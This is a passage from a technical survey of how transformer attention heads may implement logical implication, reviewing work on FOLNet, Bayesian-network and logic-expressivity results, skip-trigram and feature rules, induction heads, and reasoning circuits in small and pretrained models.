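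Training can determine whether a particular model chains forward or backward. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) examines a small model trained to find paths in trees, and reports that it mainly chains backward, climbing one level from the goal per layer. A model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 levels this way. The paper tests this explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces a head's activity with its activity on other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The explanation did not fit the heads in two of the layers across all the data, so it is incomplete even for this small model. The paper still shows how to determine the direction of inference by testing how later layers use the retrieved vector, which a plot of attention weights cannot show.

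### Implications as relations between tokens

Keys and values are not the only candidates for premises and conclusions. Chen (2023), in *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias*, treats each token as an object, and gives scores to statements about a single token or about a pair of tokens. A score is the log-odds of the statement, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 0 means an even chance and a positive number means "probably true". Chen's network, FOLNet, has seven operators that derive new statements from old ones, and two of them together have the form of attention. One computes a relation between two tokens as a dot product, like a query-key score. The other, called join, computes a new property of token $x$ from a property of the other tokens:

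$$u(x) = \sum_a K(x, a)\, v(a)$$

Here softmax normalises $K$ over the tokens $a$. In Chen's example, $K(x, a)$ represents "x was born in a", $v(a)$ represents "a is the USA", and the output is "x is a US citizen". The value is a premise, the attention weight is also a statement, and the conclusion appears only in the output. This arrangement differs from both Tarau's and Phan and Yamamoto's.

Chen derives such operators from modus ponens by a series of approximations. One approximation assumes the premises are independent and adds their log-odds, which gives an upper bound on the probability that all of them hold. The bound is exact only for a single premise. Two independent premises with probability 0.9 are both true with probability 0.81, but adding their log-odds gives 0.99. Softmax introduces a further error because its weights sum to 1, so it averages the log-odds instead of adding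 them. Equally weighted premises with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, while the probability of both is 0.09.

The derivation also contains a function that distinguishes implication from equivalence. When A is false, A → B implies nothing about B, so Chen's function $\ln(1 + 2e^z)$ leaves B at an even chance. The join operator omits this function, and Chen allows the omission if the implication is read as "if and only if". Under that reading, someone not born in the USA is not a citizen, which does not follow from the implication alone.

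Trained on text with all its operators, the smaller version of FOLNet averaged 87.7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 83.1 for BERT, a widely used transformer. On FOLIO, a test of first-order reasoning, it scored 64.2% against BERT's 57.8%, a difference of about 13 of the 204 validation examples. However, FOLNet has a separate branch for relations between tokens, which transformers lack. With that branch but only the two attention-like operators, it averaged 84.0 on GLUE, compared with 82.7 for a BERT that Chen retrained under the same settings. So most of the gain came from operators that an ordinary transformer does not have. The match between formulas applies to trained softmax transformers, but Chen does not show that the numbers in their value vectors are the log-odds of any statement.

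### Implications as links between neurons

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) places implications at a finer scale, between individual neurons. Its language model consists of neurons with non-negative activity. If neuron $i$ has activity $X(i)$ and the link from $i$ to $j$ has strength $\sigma(i,j)$, a step of inference adds $X(i)\,\sigma(i,j)$ to the evidence for $j$. Another step strengthens the link from $i$ to $j$ when activity in $i$ comes just before activity in $j$. The links $\sigma$ change as the model reads, while a separate set of links stays fixed after training. In this report's terms, the changing links are implication instances and the fixed links are weight rules.

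Kosowski and colleagues relate this to a standard axiom of logic. If the context implies both i → j and i, then it also implies j. This inference is valid, and its conclusion still depends on the context. Tarau's formula about words does not guarantee that dependence.

The reading fits because the model uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax. Ignoring the gradual decay of old links, we can rearrange the sum over earlier positions $\tau$ so that entry $j$ of the output is

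$$\sum_\tau (q \cdot k_\tau)\, v_\tau(j) = \sum_i q(i) \Big[ \sum_\tau k_\tau(i)\, v_\tau(j) \Big]$$

The bracketed term is $\sigma(i,j)$. It doesn't depend on the query, so the model can build it up as it processes the input and apply it to any later query. Softmax attention exponentiates the whole dot product and divides by a total that also depends on the query, so it can't be replaced by a fixed table of links between these neurons. Linear attention also avoids the competition described earlier. If "bird" has equally strong links to "flies" and "sings", both receive the full contribution.

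Kosowski and colleagues prove that their local rules for neurons and links are equivalent to the equations of their own model. A version designed for GPUs rivalled GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. *The Equations of Reasoning* (2026), a post from Pathway, the company where they developed the model, makes the stronger claim that attention becomes "weighted modus ponens". Pathway supports this with a chain of simulations in which the local rules can reproduce the model, and the model can reproduce attention. This shows that the rules are expressive enough to reproduce attention, but not that a trained softmax head stores implications between neurons.

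In the original paper, Kosowski and colleagues use the word "implication" more carefully. They describe $\sigma(i,j)$ as a bias in what the system is likely to consider next, and say it is not a truth value. They also note that a link grows when one activation follows another, even if the first did not cause the second. Such a link is closer to an association than to a rule that holds whenever its premise does.

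### Attention as "and", the feed-forward block as "or"

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, divides the logical work between the two parts of a layer. A Bayesian network represents how the probabilities of statements depend on one another, and belief propagation is an algorithm that updates these probabilities by passing messages between connected statements. In Coppola's construction, each token represents one statement. Two heads each find one neighbouring statement and copy its probability into a separate entry of the residual stream. The feed-forward block then combines the two probabilities, $m_0$ and $m_1$, into a new probability $m$ by multiplying their odds:

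$$\frac{m}{1 - m} = \frac{m_0}{1 - m_0} \cdot \frac{m_1}{1 - m_1}$$

Coppola calls attention "and" because both inputs must be in the stream before the feed-forward block runs, and calls the block "or" because it draws a conclusion from the gathered evidence. Coppola points out that no head computes a conjunction. The "and" means that two results are present in the same vector, whether the statements they describe are true or false.

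The formula for $m$ is not "or" in the usual sense either. In Coppola's example, "Jack likes Jill" has probability 0.8 and "Jill likes Jack" has probability 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 to the conclusion that they date. If the two inputs were independent, the probability of both would be 0.32 and of at least one, 0.88. When one input is nearly certain and the other nearly impossible, "and" should give a value near 0 and "or" a value near 1, but the formula can give 0.5 because the evidence cancels. The formula is a sensible way to combine two independent pieces of evidence about one statement. It is also exactly the sum of log-odds that Chen uses to approximate "and". The same arithmetic can therefore stand for "and" in one account and "or" in another, which suggests that the labels depend more on the author's framework than on the computation.

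Coppola proved several results and verified them in the proof checker Lean. For any network of connected statements, there are weights with which a transformer performs belief propagation exactly. If the connections form a tree, enough passes give the correct probability for every statement. A more general theorem covers transformers with any weights, provided their feed-forward blocks use the sigmoid function. Coppola calls its proof definitional because it constructs the graph from the weights so that belief propagation on the graph matches the transformer's computation. The theorem therefore holds for both random and trained weights, and cannot help identify transformers that reason.

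The theorem covers only sigmoid blocks, so it does not apply to the ReLU block described in the first section, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The theorem's sigmoid block also converts the probabilities it receives to log-odds, which the standard block does not do. Coppola trained a small ReLU transformer on 18,000 random two-variable problems, and on 2,000 others its answers differed from the exact probabilities by less than 0.001 on average. This shows that training can produce accurate answers to this task, but as Coppola acknowledges, it does not show whether the quantities inside the network are those of belief propagation.

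### Logics that describe what a transformer can compute

Other theorems connecting transformers to logic do cover standard softmax attention. Researchers treat the whole network as a device that accepts or rejects strings, and look for a logical language whose formulas define exactly the sets of strings that such networks can accept. The formulas contain quantifiers such as "there is an earlier position where", or counts such as "at least five positions where".

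*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) builds on one such result, which Li and Cotterell proved in 2025 for softmax transformers with a causal mask, fixed-precision numbers and no information about position beyond the mask. These transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings definable in a logic that can refer only to the current position and earlier ones. For example, the logic can express "the text begins with a, and b appears later" by requiring a position with b that has an earlier position with a, which itself has nothing before it.

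The result applies to any network with these features, whether trained or constructed. But it shows only that the network and a formula have the same outputs. The formula need not have parts that correspond to the network's heads, and no query has to select an implication. Henry and colleagues can therefore use the theorem to prove, without looking inside either network, that if two such transformers agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too.

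The logic a transformer can express also depends on numerical precision, which has little to do with how a head selects information. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that read graphs and receive no information about position. With exact real numbers, a network that combines attention with messages between neighbours can detect that a graph has more nodes labelled p than nodes labelled q, but not that it has at least ten labelled p. With the same attention formula and the rounded numbers that computers use, the reverse is true.

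The logic also changes with the architecture. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) consider the original two-part design, again with rounded numbers and no information about position. Their logic can count tokens in the input up to a fixed limit and can refer to earlier positions in the output. When such a transformer accepts or rejects an input, its decision depends only on these limited counts, not on the order of the tokens.

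None of these theorems can establish whether a network chains backward from a goal or forward from the facts. Two networks that differ in this way may accept exactly the same strings, and the same formula then describes both.

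## Conditional rules stored in a head's weights

A weight rule comes from training and applies in every prompt where its conditions hold, unlike an implication instance such as Anna → Rome. In principle, researchers can find such a weight rule by reading the weights, without running the model. It is less clear whether the patterns they find behave like implications.

### Skip-trigrams and their bug

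In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues read each head's two vocabulary tables, one for where it attends and one for what it writes, as a list of skip-trigrams of the form A … B → C. If the current token is B and A appeared earlier, the head attends from B to A and raises the score of C as the next token. One of their examples is Israel … K → nes, which forms the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Many of the rules copy earlier text. For example, "Ralph" is usually a single token that includes the space before it, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

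A skip-trigram resembles the Horn clause A and B → C, except that its conclusion is an increase in C's score rather than a statement. A head can't store arbitrary clauses of this kind, because its query-key circuit depends only on A and B, and its output-value circuit depends only on A and C. The boost to C is therefore the product of an attention weight and an effect that is the same for every B.

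Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "keep" gets an attention weight of 0.6 from "in" and 0.3 from "at", and that full attention to "keep" would raise the score of "mind" by 4 and of "bay" by 2. The head then gives these boosts:

| Text so far | Boost to "mind" | Boost to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| keep … at | 1.2 | 0.6 |

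The head supports both idioms, but it also supports "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and after "at" it boosts "mind" more than "bay". Changing the numbers wouldn't fix this, because both rows always have the same ratio. The head has merged the two clauses we wanted, "keep and in → mind" and "keep and at → bay", into one rule that boosts both words after either preposition.

Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs, and think the trade-off probably benefits the model overall. Other components can also hide the bug. The direct path from the current token to the output can raise the probability of "mind" after every "in" and "bay" after every "at", or a second head can handle one of the idioms.

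A large entry in a table may also be useless. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer model with a feed-forward block and measured how much each connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs affected its predictions. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection could only make predictions worse. Connections like this arise because the model represents 4,096 tokens as vectors of only 256 numbers, so the vectors of unrelated tokens overlap.

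That connection bypasses the heads, but Turner and colleagues saw the same pattern among query-key weights. They could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output and raise the loss by only about 0.01. Even so, a substantial share of the connections they sampled clearly helped, which would leave tens of millions to read in a model with 2.9 million parameters. (The count exceeds the number of parameters because every pair of endpoints gets its own entry.)

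### Rules about features

Beyond the first layer, a head's input no longer stands for a single token, so rules need other units. The usual choice is features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x_j \approx \sum_b f_b(x_j)\, d_b$$

Here $d_b$ is the vector for feature $b$, and $f_b(x_j) \ge 0$ measures how active that feature is at position $j$. Researchers normally label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for explicit rules instead. They trained another autoencoder on the output of each head and asked which input features activate a given output feature $u$.

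Substituting the sum into the attention formulas (and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$) gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\, S_{ab}, \qquad S_{ab} = d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_b$$

$$u \cdot r_i \approx \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \sum_b f_b(x_j)\, V_b, \qquad V_b = u^\top W_V d_b$$

The attention score $S_{ab}$ measures how strongly query feature $a$ attends to key feature $b$. The value score $V_b$ measures how much $b$ promotes or suppresses $u$ once the head attends to it. Friedman and colleagues derive several kinds of rule from these two numbers:

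- **Skip-gram rules**, [b] … [a] → u, need a high attention score and a positive value score. Their illustration is "[Canadian city] … speaks → English".
- **Absence rules**, [b′] … [a] ↛ u, need a high attention score and a low value score, so that b′ suppresses the output: "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English".
- **Counting rules** arise when promoting and suppressing keys compete, and the result depends on how many there are of each.

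### The test on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 144 heads. The dictionary of input features has 24,576 entries, so each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of key and query features. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by gradients, which measure how much the output feature would change on sample text if a pair contributed slightly more to the attention score. The top pairs form a list of rules joined by "or", so $u$ should be active whenever any of them applies.

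A rule applies if its query feature is active at the current token and its key feature is active there or earlier. This prediction doesn't depend on attention weights or competition between keys. The test therefore treats each rule as an ordinary Horn clause, so it tests the implication reading fairly directly.

For each head, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features. For each feature, they collected the text prefixes that activated it most and an equal number that didn't activate it (100 of each in the main text, 150 in the appendix). They measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well. The gradient ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than the score ranking,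 but with lower precision. In higher layers, F1 was generally lower and features needed more rules, which may be partly due to the underlying dictionary.

The 144 output dictionaries have 2,048 features each. At a hundred rules per feature, a full description would contain about 29 million rules, while GPT-2 small's attention layers have about 28 million weights.

The test is also weakest at detecting false implications, which matters most when reading the rules as implications. An implication is false only when its premises hold and its conclusion doesn't, and such cases lower precision. But the inactive prefixes were random, so few of them would have contained a rule's premises. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours recall over precision for this reason.

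Friedman and colleagues' clearest example is a first-layer feature that responds to sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". The top pair has "If" as its key and "then" as its query, and it explains most of what the feature does. The rule's conclusion is that the output feature becomes active. It is not a prediction of "then", which is already the current token. Both premises have readable names, but they don't assign any tokens to the output feature, and the rule doesn't specify what that feature does later in the network.

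Further down the same list, the key "Both" is paired with the queries "pos69" and "pos81", which seem to stand for positions 69 and 81 in a text. The study used sequences of 64 tokens, so those rules could never have applied in it, much as "utions" never follows "IN".

Other features need a longer list of alternative rules. One such feature responds to passages about cars, and its rules pair keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" with queries such as "cruise", "seat" and "sober". The list is still easy to understand because each rule works independently of the others.

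Each rule uses only one feature per position, whereas real attention scores add up many pairs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used the same expansion to explain individual predictions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Their prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two matches draw attention to "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matches "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" features match each other. If each match adds 2 to the score, a position with one match gets about 7 times the weight of a position with none, and a position with both gets about 55 times. This differs from joining two premises with "and", where one match alone would have no effect, and from "or", where the second match would add nothing.

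### Rules with exceptions

To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the top-scoring pair for each output feature and looked for a distractor, which is another key feature that gets a higher attention score from the same query feature and has a negative value score. For example, one first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", and so to the ends of web addresses, but not if the address contains "twitter". The rule is "conclude u unless the distractor is present", which is non-monotonic, like the rule that birds fly unless they are penguins.

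The published scores show how this exception works. With "com" as the query, "://" has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119, while "twitter" has an attention score of 0.097 and a value score of −0.007. Suppose both features are active with strength 1 and the head divides its attention equally between them. The output falls from 0.119 to 0.056, and all but 0.0035 of the drop comes from the attention "://" loses. The exception therefore depends almost entirely on softmax making the keys compete, and the head holds no rule that "twitter" implies the opposite conclusion.

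Friedman and colleagues give three different figures for how common absence rules are. In the abstract, they find them in over a quarter of features, already in the first layer. In the introduction, also in connection with the first layer, they say that over a third of skip-gram features have a distractor, and in the results section they say that a majority do. The figures probably differ partly because they cover different layers, since a plot in the appendix shows that distractors become more common with depth. It is safe to conclude that more than a quarter of first-layer features have one.

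That figure counts distractors in the weights, where one suitable entry among 24,576 is enough, even if its value score is as close to zero as that of "twitter". Distractors are rarer in actual text, where between 5% and 25% of examples containing a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. These examples had lower activations on average.

That average could reflect other differences between the texts, so Friedman and colleagues also intervened on the input. For first-layer features, they found the token that most strongly activates the distractor and put one to four copies of it in front of texts containing the skip-gram pattern. The output feature's average activation fell as they added copies. Any extra token takes some attention, so repeating the experiment with neutral words would show how much of the drop is specific to the distractor. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with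 a fixed implication, since the premises were present throughout.

Counting rules also differ from logic, because repeating a premise in a proof changes nothing. One first-layer feature, for example, tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. A head can count like this if it also attends to a default token at the start of the text. Suppose the default token has an attention score of 2 and a value vector of zero, and each "games" has a score of 0. Ignoring other tokens, one occurrence of "games" gets 12% of the attention, two get 21% and four get 35%, so the output grows with the count.

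If promoting and suppressing keys have equal scores and opposite values, the output is positive only when the promoting keys outnumber the suppressing ones, so no single pair of premises determines the conclusion.

### Checking rules by experiment

A rule can fit every example examined and still be wrong. In *HeadVis*, a study of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head that links the two tokens of a year. The tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". Attention patterns and feature pairs both suggested that the rule covered all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, strong attention stopped at 1986. The same head also links the parts of long words and links each line break to a previous one, so it holds several unrelated rules.

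Another of their heads passed a stricter test. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happens because, in the query-key circuit, a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is unrelated to the keys of other cities (0.01). This is a weight rule, since it holds across prompts and the weights explain it. But in ordinary text the head also did things that the rule didn't predict.

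Another way to check a rule is to run it in place of the head. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that take a text and output an attention pattern. The best program for each head overlapped with the head's real pattern by 69% on average in GPT-2 small and 79% in Llama-3B. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16%.

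The heads that programs imitate best are often those that contribute least to the model. A substantial share of the GPT-2 heads matched programs that attend mainly to the first token. In TinyLlama, deleting heads harmed the model no more than replacing them with programs, for up to about a quarter of the heads. Beyond that point replacing them worked better, so the programs do capture something the model uses. But they describe only where a head attends, and the head's output still depends on the original value vectors.

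### Values built to be readable

Friedman and colleagues had to train extra networks to interpret what heads output. Mark Oskin's *Legible-by-Construction* instead changes the head itself. Each entry of the value vector passes through a sigmoid, $v = \sigma(W_V x)$, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can represent how clearly a feature is present at a token. Attention then averages these entries over the positions it reads. In a Boolean version, the head computes two sets of such entries, A and B, and the value vector contains "A and B" and "A and not B". This "not" is explicit and applies within one token, unlike the exception for "twitter", which comes from competition between positions.

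Training also penalises values that are often above 0, values near ½, or both, because the sigmoid alone doesn't make an entry readable. Oskin calls an entry selective if it varies with context and lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1 for more than half of all tokens. In five designs that penalised only values often above 0, 44% to 62% of entries were selective. With both penalties, 38% to 59% were. The share rose with depth, reaching 70% to 95% in the deepest layers. In a middle layer, some selective entries responded to a recognisable topic (businesses, taxes, concerns), but only about half had a clear meaning. If that share holds elsewhere, between a fifth and a third of all entries have a clear meaning.

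The drop in performance depends on the design, as these results for 125-million-parameter models show. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Selective entries | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | – | 25.4% | 109 |
| Sigmoid in every head, first penalty only | 44% | 21.4% | 190 |
| Sigmoid in every head, both penalties | 59% | 23.1% | 146 |
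| Boolean values in half the heads, first penalty only | 60% | 27.3% | 94 |

Oskin trained each model once, so the smaller differences may be noise, and he describes the overall result as parity. Two models that combined Boolean attention with a redesigned feed-forward block give some reason to doubt this. After one pass through the data, their LAMBADA perplexities were 110 and 116, against 109 for the ordinary transformer. After a second pass, they were 95 and 98, against 78.

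Oskin leaves the output matrix $W_O$ unconstrained in all these models. When he forced each head to write directly in vocabulary tokens, the heads collapsed to a constant output that ignored the context. The follow-up, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), keeps the constraint on the value for the same reason. So we can read what a head has detected from a readable entry, but not what the head outputs as a result.

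### What matches and what gets copied

"If key then value" can be the wrong form for a rule even when the keys and values are readable. A skip-gram rule assumes that the same feature attracts attention and produces the output, but Friedman and colleagues warn that these can be different features. For example, an output feature might be active whenever the previous word is an adjective. The head attends to that word because of its position, but the output depends on its being an adjective. The positional feature then has a high attention score and no value score, and the adjective feature has the reverse. The researchers' search starts from high value scores, so it would miss the positional feature.

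Skip-trigrams avoid the problem because the same token A appears in both tables. Deeper in the network, a position carries many features at once, and being the previous word doesn't imply being an adjective, so the head's rule there is closer to "if position j matches the query, and c holds at position j, then u". The key and the value both supply premises, much as in Chen's account of attention.

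Trained models contain heads like this. One that Luger and colleagues studied helps with rhyming verse. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because it matches the sound at the end of the current line with a line break after a similar sound. The rhyme determines only where the head attends. The head copies just the line break feature, which makes the model more likely to start a new line.

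In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to the option carrying a "correct answer" feature and pass on its label, which here is B. They tested this account by weakening the feature on B, adding it to other options, and tracking how the model's answer changed. The heads' weights contain a way of finding the marked option and copying its label. They can't also contain the rule "correct answer → B", because the next question's answer may be C, so the prompt supplies that link.

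## Heads that look up an implication stated in the prompt

An implication instance, unlike a weight rule, exists only in the prompt that states it, so researchers have to study it while the model is running. The best-understood mechanism for using such instances is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues first described.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the token A followed directly by B, and later reaches A again. An induction head then raises the score of B as the next token. It takes two layers:

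1. In an earlier layer, a head at B's position attends to the position just before it and adds information about A to B's residual stream.
2. When the text reaches A again, the induction head computes a query from that token.
3. The key at B's position comes from the information that the earlier head copied there, so it matches the query.
4. The value at B's position comes from B itself, so the induction head writes B into the stream at the second A.

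The first step lets the head complete pairs that never occurred in training. Without that step, the key at B's position could depend only on B and its place in the text, so the head could link A to B only as a skip-trigram, for pairs that training had stored in the weights.

Tarau proposes this arrangement, in which the earlier pair is the clause A → B and the second A is the query that selects it. The head that copies A forward is needed to form the clause, but it doesn't apply any implication itself.

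### A small model that writes out its proof

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a transformer on a task where the pairs are actual implications. The model must decide whether an implication between two letters follows from five others listed in the prompt. For example, it might have to test A → F given C → D, A → B, B → C, E → F and D → E. It has to write the rules in order, from A → B to E → F, and then 1 for yes. If the chain breaks, it fills the remaining places with underscores and ends with 0. In logical terms, this procedure uses modus ponens for the steps from A to F and Gentzen's rule for introducing an implication to conclude A → F.

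The model has two layers with one head each, no feed-forward blocks and 144,384 parameters. Maltoni and Ferrara generated 4,096 examples, trained it on three quarters of them and kept the rest for validation. It got every token right on close to 100% of the problems in both sets. There are about 469 billion possible problems, so memorisation can't explain the result. Two layers are enough because the model writes down each step and can then attend to what it has written. Chaining several rules inside the network, before writing anything, takes more layers.

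Two kinds of lookup alternate as the model writes:

| | Rule completion | Rule chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Output so far | A → | A → B, |
| Query | A | B |
| Where the matching key is | at the B in the rule A → B | at the B in the rule B → C |
| Value | B | B |
| Next token | B | B |
| Average attention on the expected position | 99.2% | 99.8% |

Rule completion works as the implication reading predicts. The head finds A and returns B, which was not in the query.

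Rule chaining finds B and returns B, so it locates the next rule but derives nothing new. The first layer has already copied B to the comma where the search starts. The search may still help distinguish a letter that starts a rule from one that doesn't. If the chain ends at C → K and no rule starts with K, the model has to write an underscore instead of K. Maltoni and Ferrara don't explain how it does this, which would be worth knowing because softmax has to distribute its weight even when nothing matches.

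The attention figures are averages over 4,096 new problems. To find out what the queries, keys and values contained, Maltoni and Ferrara applied an approximate inverse of each weight matrix and converted the result into tokens. In every case, the expected letter had an average rank between 1.000 and 1.040, where an average of 1 means it always came first. Few studies of attention have such direct evidence about both the query-key match and the content of the values.

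This evidence is limited because Maltoni and Ferrara observed the model without intervening on its heads. Their generated problems also never contain two rules with the same premise, so the clauses never compete as the two facts about Anna did. Attention of 99% on one position therefore doesn't show what the head would do with a tie.

The final verdict needs a separate mechanism. One attention link copies F from the question to the last position, and others check whether F appears as a conclusion in the chain. In one training run, the model wrote every chain correctly by epoch 50, but only 54.7% of its verdicts were right. Verdict accuracy caught up around epoch 65.

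### When training supplies only the answer

About 20% of training runs for the two-layer model converged within 250 epochs, compared with 80% for a model with six layers, eight heads per layer and feed-forward blocks. Maltoni and Ferrara analysed only models that had converged and found largely the same lookup mechanism in each.

The intermediate steps matter even more. When the training data contained only the verdict, the larger model memorised 150,000 examples and did little better than chance on new ones. On an earlier version of the dataset, a two-layer model did learn to give correct verdicts without intermediate steps, but tests showed that it did so by counting the distinct letters in each problem. In that version, "yes" problems always used six different letters and "no" problems always used seven. Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in this model.

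Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, also trained models to output only a label. One of their inputs is the string "ceynpybpzvscvz". The first and last letters, c and z, are the starting points, and each pair between them is a rule (e → y, n → p and so on). From c, the rules c → v and v → s allow two steps. Working backward from z, p → z and n → p also allow two. The label is "true" if two steps are possible from each end and "false" if only one step is possible from each. z never follows from c, even when the label is "true", and a model can get the label right by working from either end.

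Single-layer models needed 48 heads to exceed 99% accuracy. Of the models with two to six layers and one to six heads per layer, about 97% reached that level within 1,000 epochs. Deeper models generally learned faster, while extra heads helped most in shallow ones. No model learned the three-step version, even though training accuracy was nearly perfect. Models trained without the letter p reached at most 93% accuracy on problems that contained it.

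Pirozelli and Cozman conclude that the models don't apply modus ponens step by step. They suggest that the heads recognise individual rules and the feed-forward blocks check whether those rules form a combination seen in training. By their lowest count, a two-step problem has 422,500 combinations and a three-step problem about 274 million, which would explain why the models fail at three steps.

The internal evidence for this account is less clear. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the first head always attended to the third rule in the string. Later heads moved to a neighbouring rule, sometimes forward and sometimes backward. When the third rule belonged to neither chain, the attention pattern didn't lead to an answer, yet the model still gave the right label. In a larger model, removing one head in the second layer cut accuracy from 98.9% to chance, while removing any one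 of the other three made almost no difference. The result for p is also hard to interpret because training never adjusted the input weights for that letter, so even a head that could match letters in general might have failed on it.

Together, the two studies suggest that small transformers learn rule lookup much more readily when the training text shows each step.

### From question to rule to fact in pretrained models

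These small models were trained only on logic problems. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) looked for similar mechanisms in three models trained on ordinary text: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", says that A and D are true and B is false, and asks about C. The first word of the answer should be the relevant fact, which is A for a question about C and D for a question about E. A few solved examples precede each problem.

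Hong and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts that differed in one respect, such as the letter in the question, and replaced part of a head's activity in one run with the same part from the other. If the answer shifts towards the other prompt's answer, the replaced part matters. They found 13 important heads in Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into four families. The percentages below are for one head from each family.

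| Family | Attends from | Attends mainly to | Part that shifts the answer when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating (4 heads) | the letter in the question | the conclusion of the matching rule (over 85%) | query |
| Moving (3 heads) | the last token | the letter in the question (about 50%) | value |
| Fact-processing (4 heads) | the last token | the relevant fact (about 60%) | query |
| Decision (2 heads) | the last token | the letter that answers the question (about 80%) | query |

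Other interventions tested these roles more directly. Swapping the order of the two rules leaves the answer unchanged but moves the rule that the locating heads have to find. Hong and colleagues replaced only the keys in the rules with those from the swapped prompt, and this affected the output most when done for the locating heads. They also swapped the truth values of A and B, which changed the answer from A to B. In Mistral-7B, replacing the keys in the facts had a clear effect only for a group of heads that included two fact-processing heads.

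To test whether the 13 heads were sufficient, Hong and colleagues fixed all other heads at their activity for the opposite question. The model's preference for the right answer reached 94% of its normal strength, compared with −100%, a full preference for the wrong answer, when all heads were fixed. Hong and colleagues regard every family of heads as critical, but some families affected the result more than others. Leaving the locating heads out of the 13 reduced the preference to −97%, while leaving out the fact-processing heads reduced it to 17%, which is still more than halfway from −100% to 94%. Other heads in the circuit apparently supply some of the same information as the fact-processing heads.

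The locating heads are the closest match in a pretrained model to a query that selects an implication. But they chain backward, like Phan and Yamamoto's main construction, because the query contains the goal C and matches a rule whose conclusion is C. In the rule, C comes after "A or B implies", so earlier heads could have gathered the premises at C's position for the locating head to pass on. This is a guess, because Hong and colleagues studied mostly attention patterns and did not decode the values. Selecting the rule is also not enough to produce the answer, because other heads still have to determine which premise is true.

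Accurate models can solve the same kind of problem in different ways. Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on a longer version of the task. The smallest with 100% accuracy had no separate families of heads for finding rules and processing facts. When the question was about the chain without "and" or "or", the answer was present at the queried letter after two layers, and the last layer only passed it on. Subtracting one average vector from the second layer's output made the model answer as if the question were about the other chain.

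The division of heads into families may also depend on the model and the task. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and Pan (2026) describe splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads in two Qwen3 models. They find that the tokens stating the facts still affect the answer in the middle layers, and also in late layers when a problem takes two steps.

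In syllogisms of the form "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C", the repeated term B links the premises but must not appear in the conclusion. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) reports induction heads that gather information about B and another head that appears to suppress it, so copying what matches is only part of the process. In one important step, the position that received the most attention got only about 15% of it, which is much less concentrated than in Maltoni and Ferrara's model.

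### Matching roles instead of words

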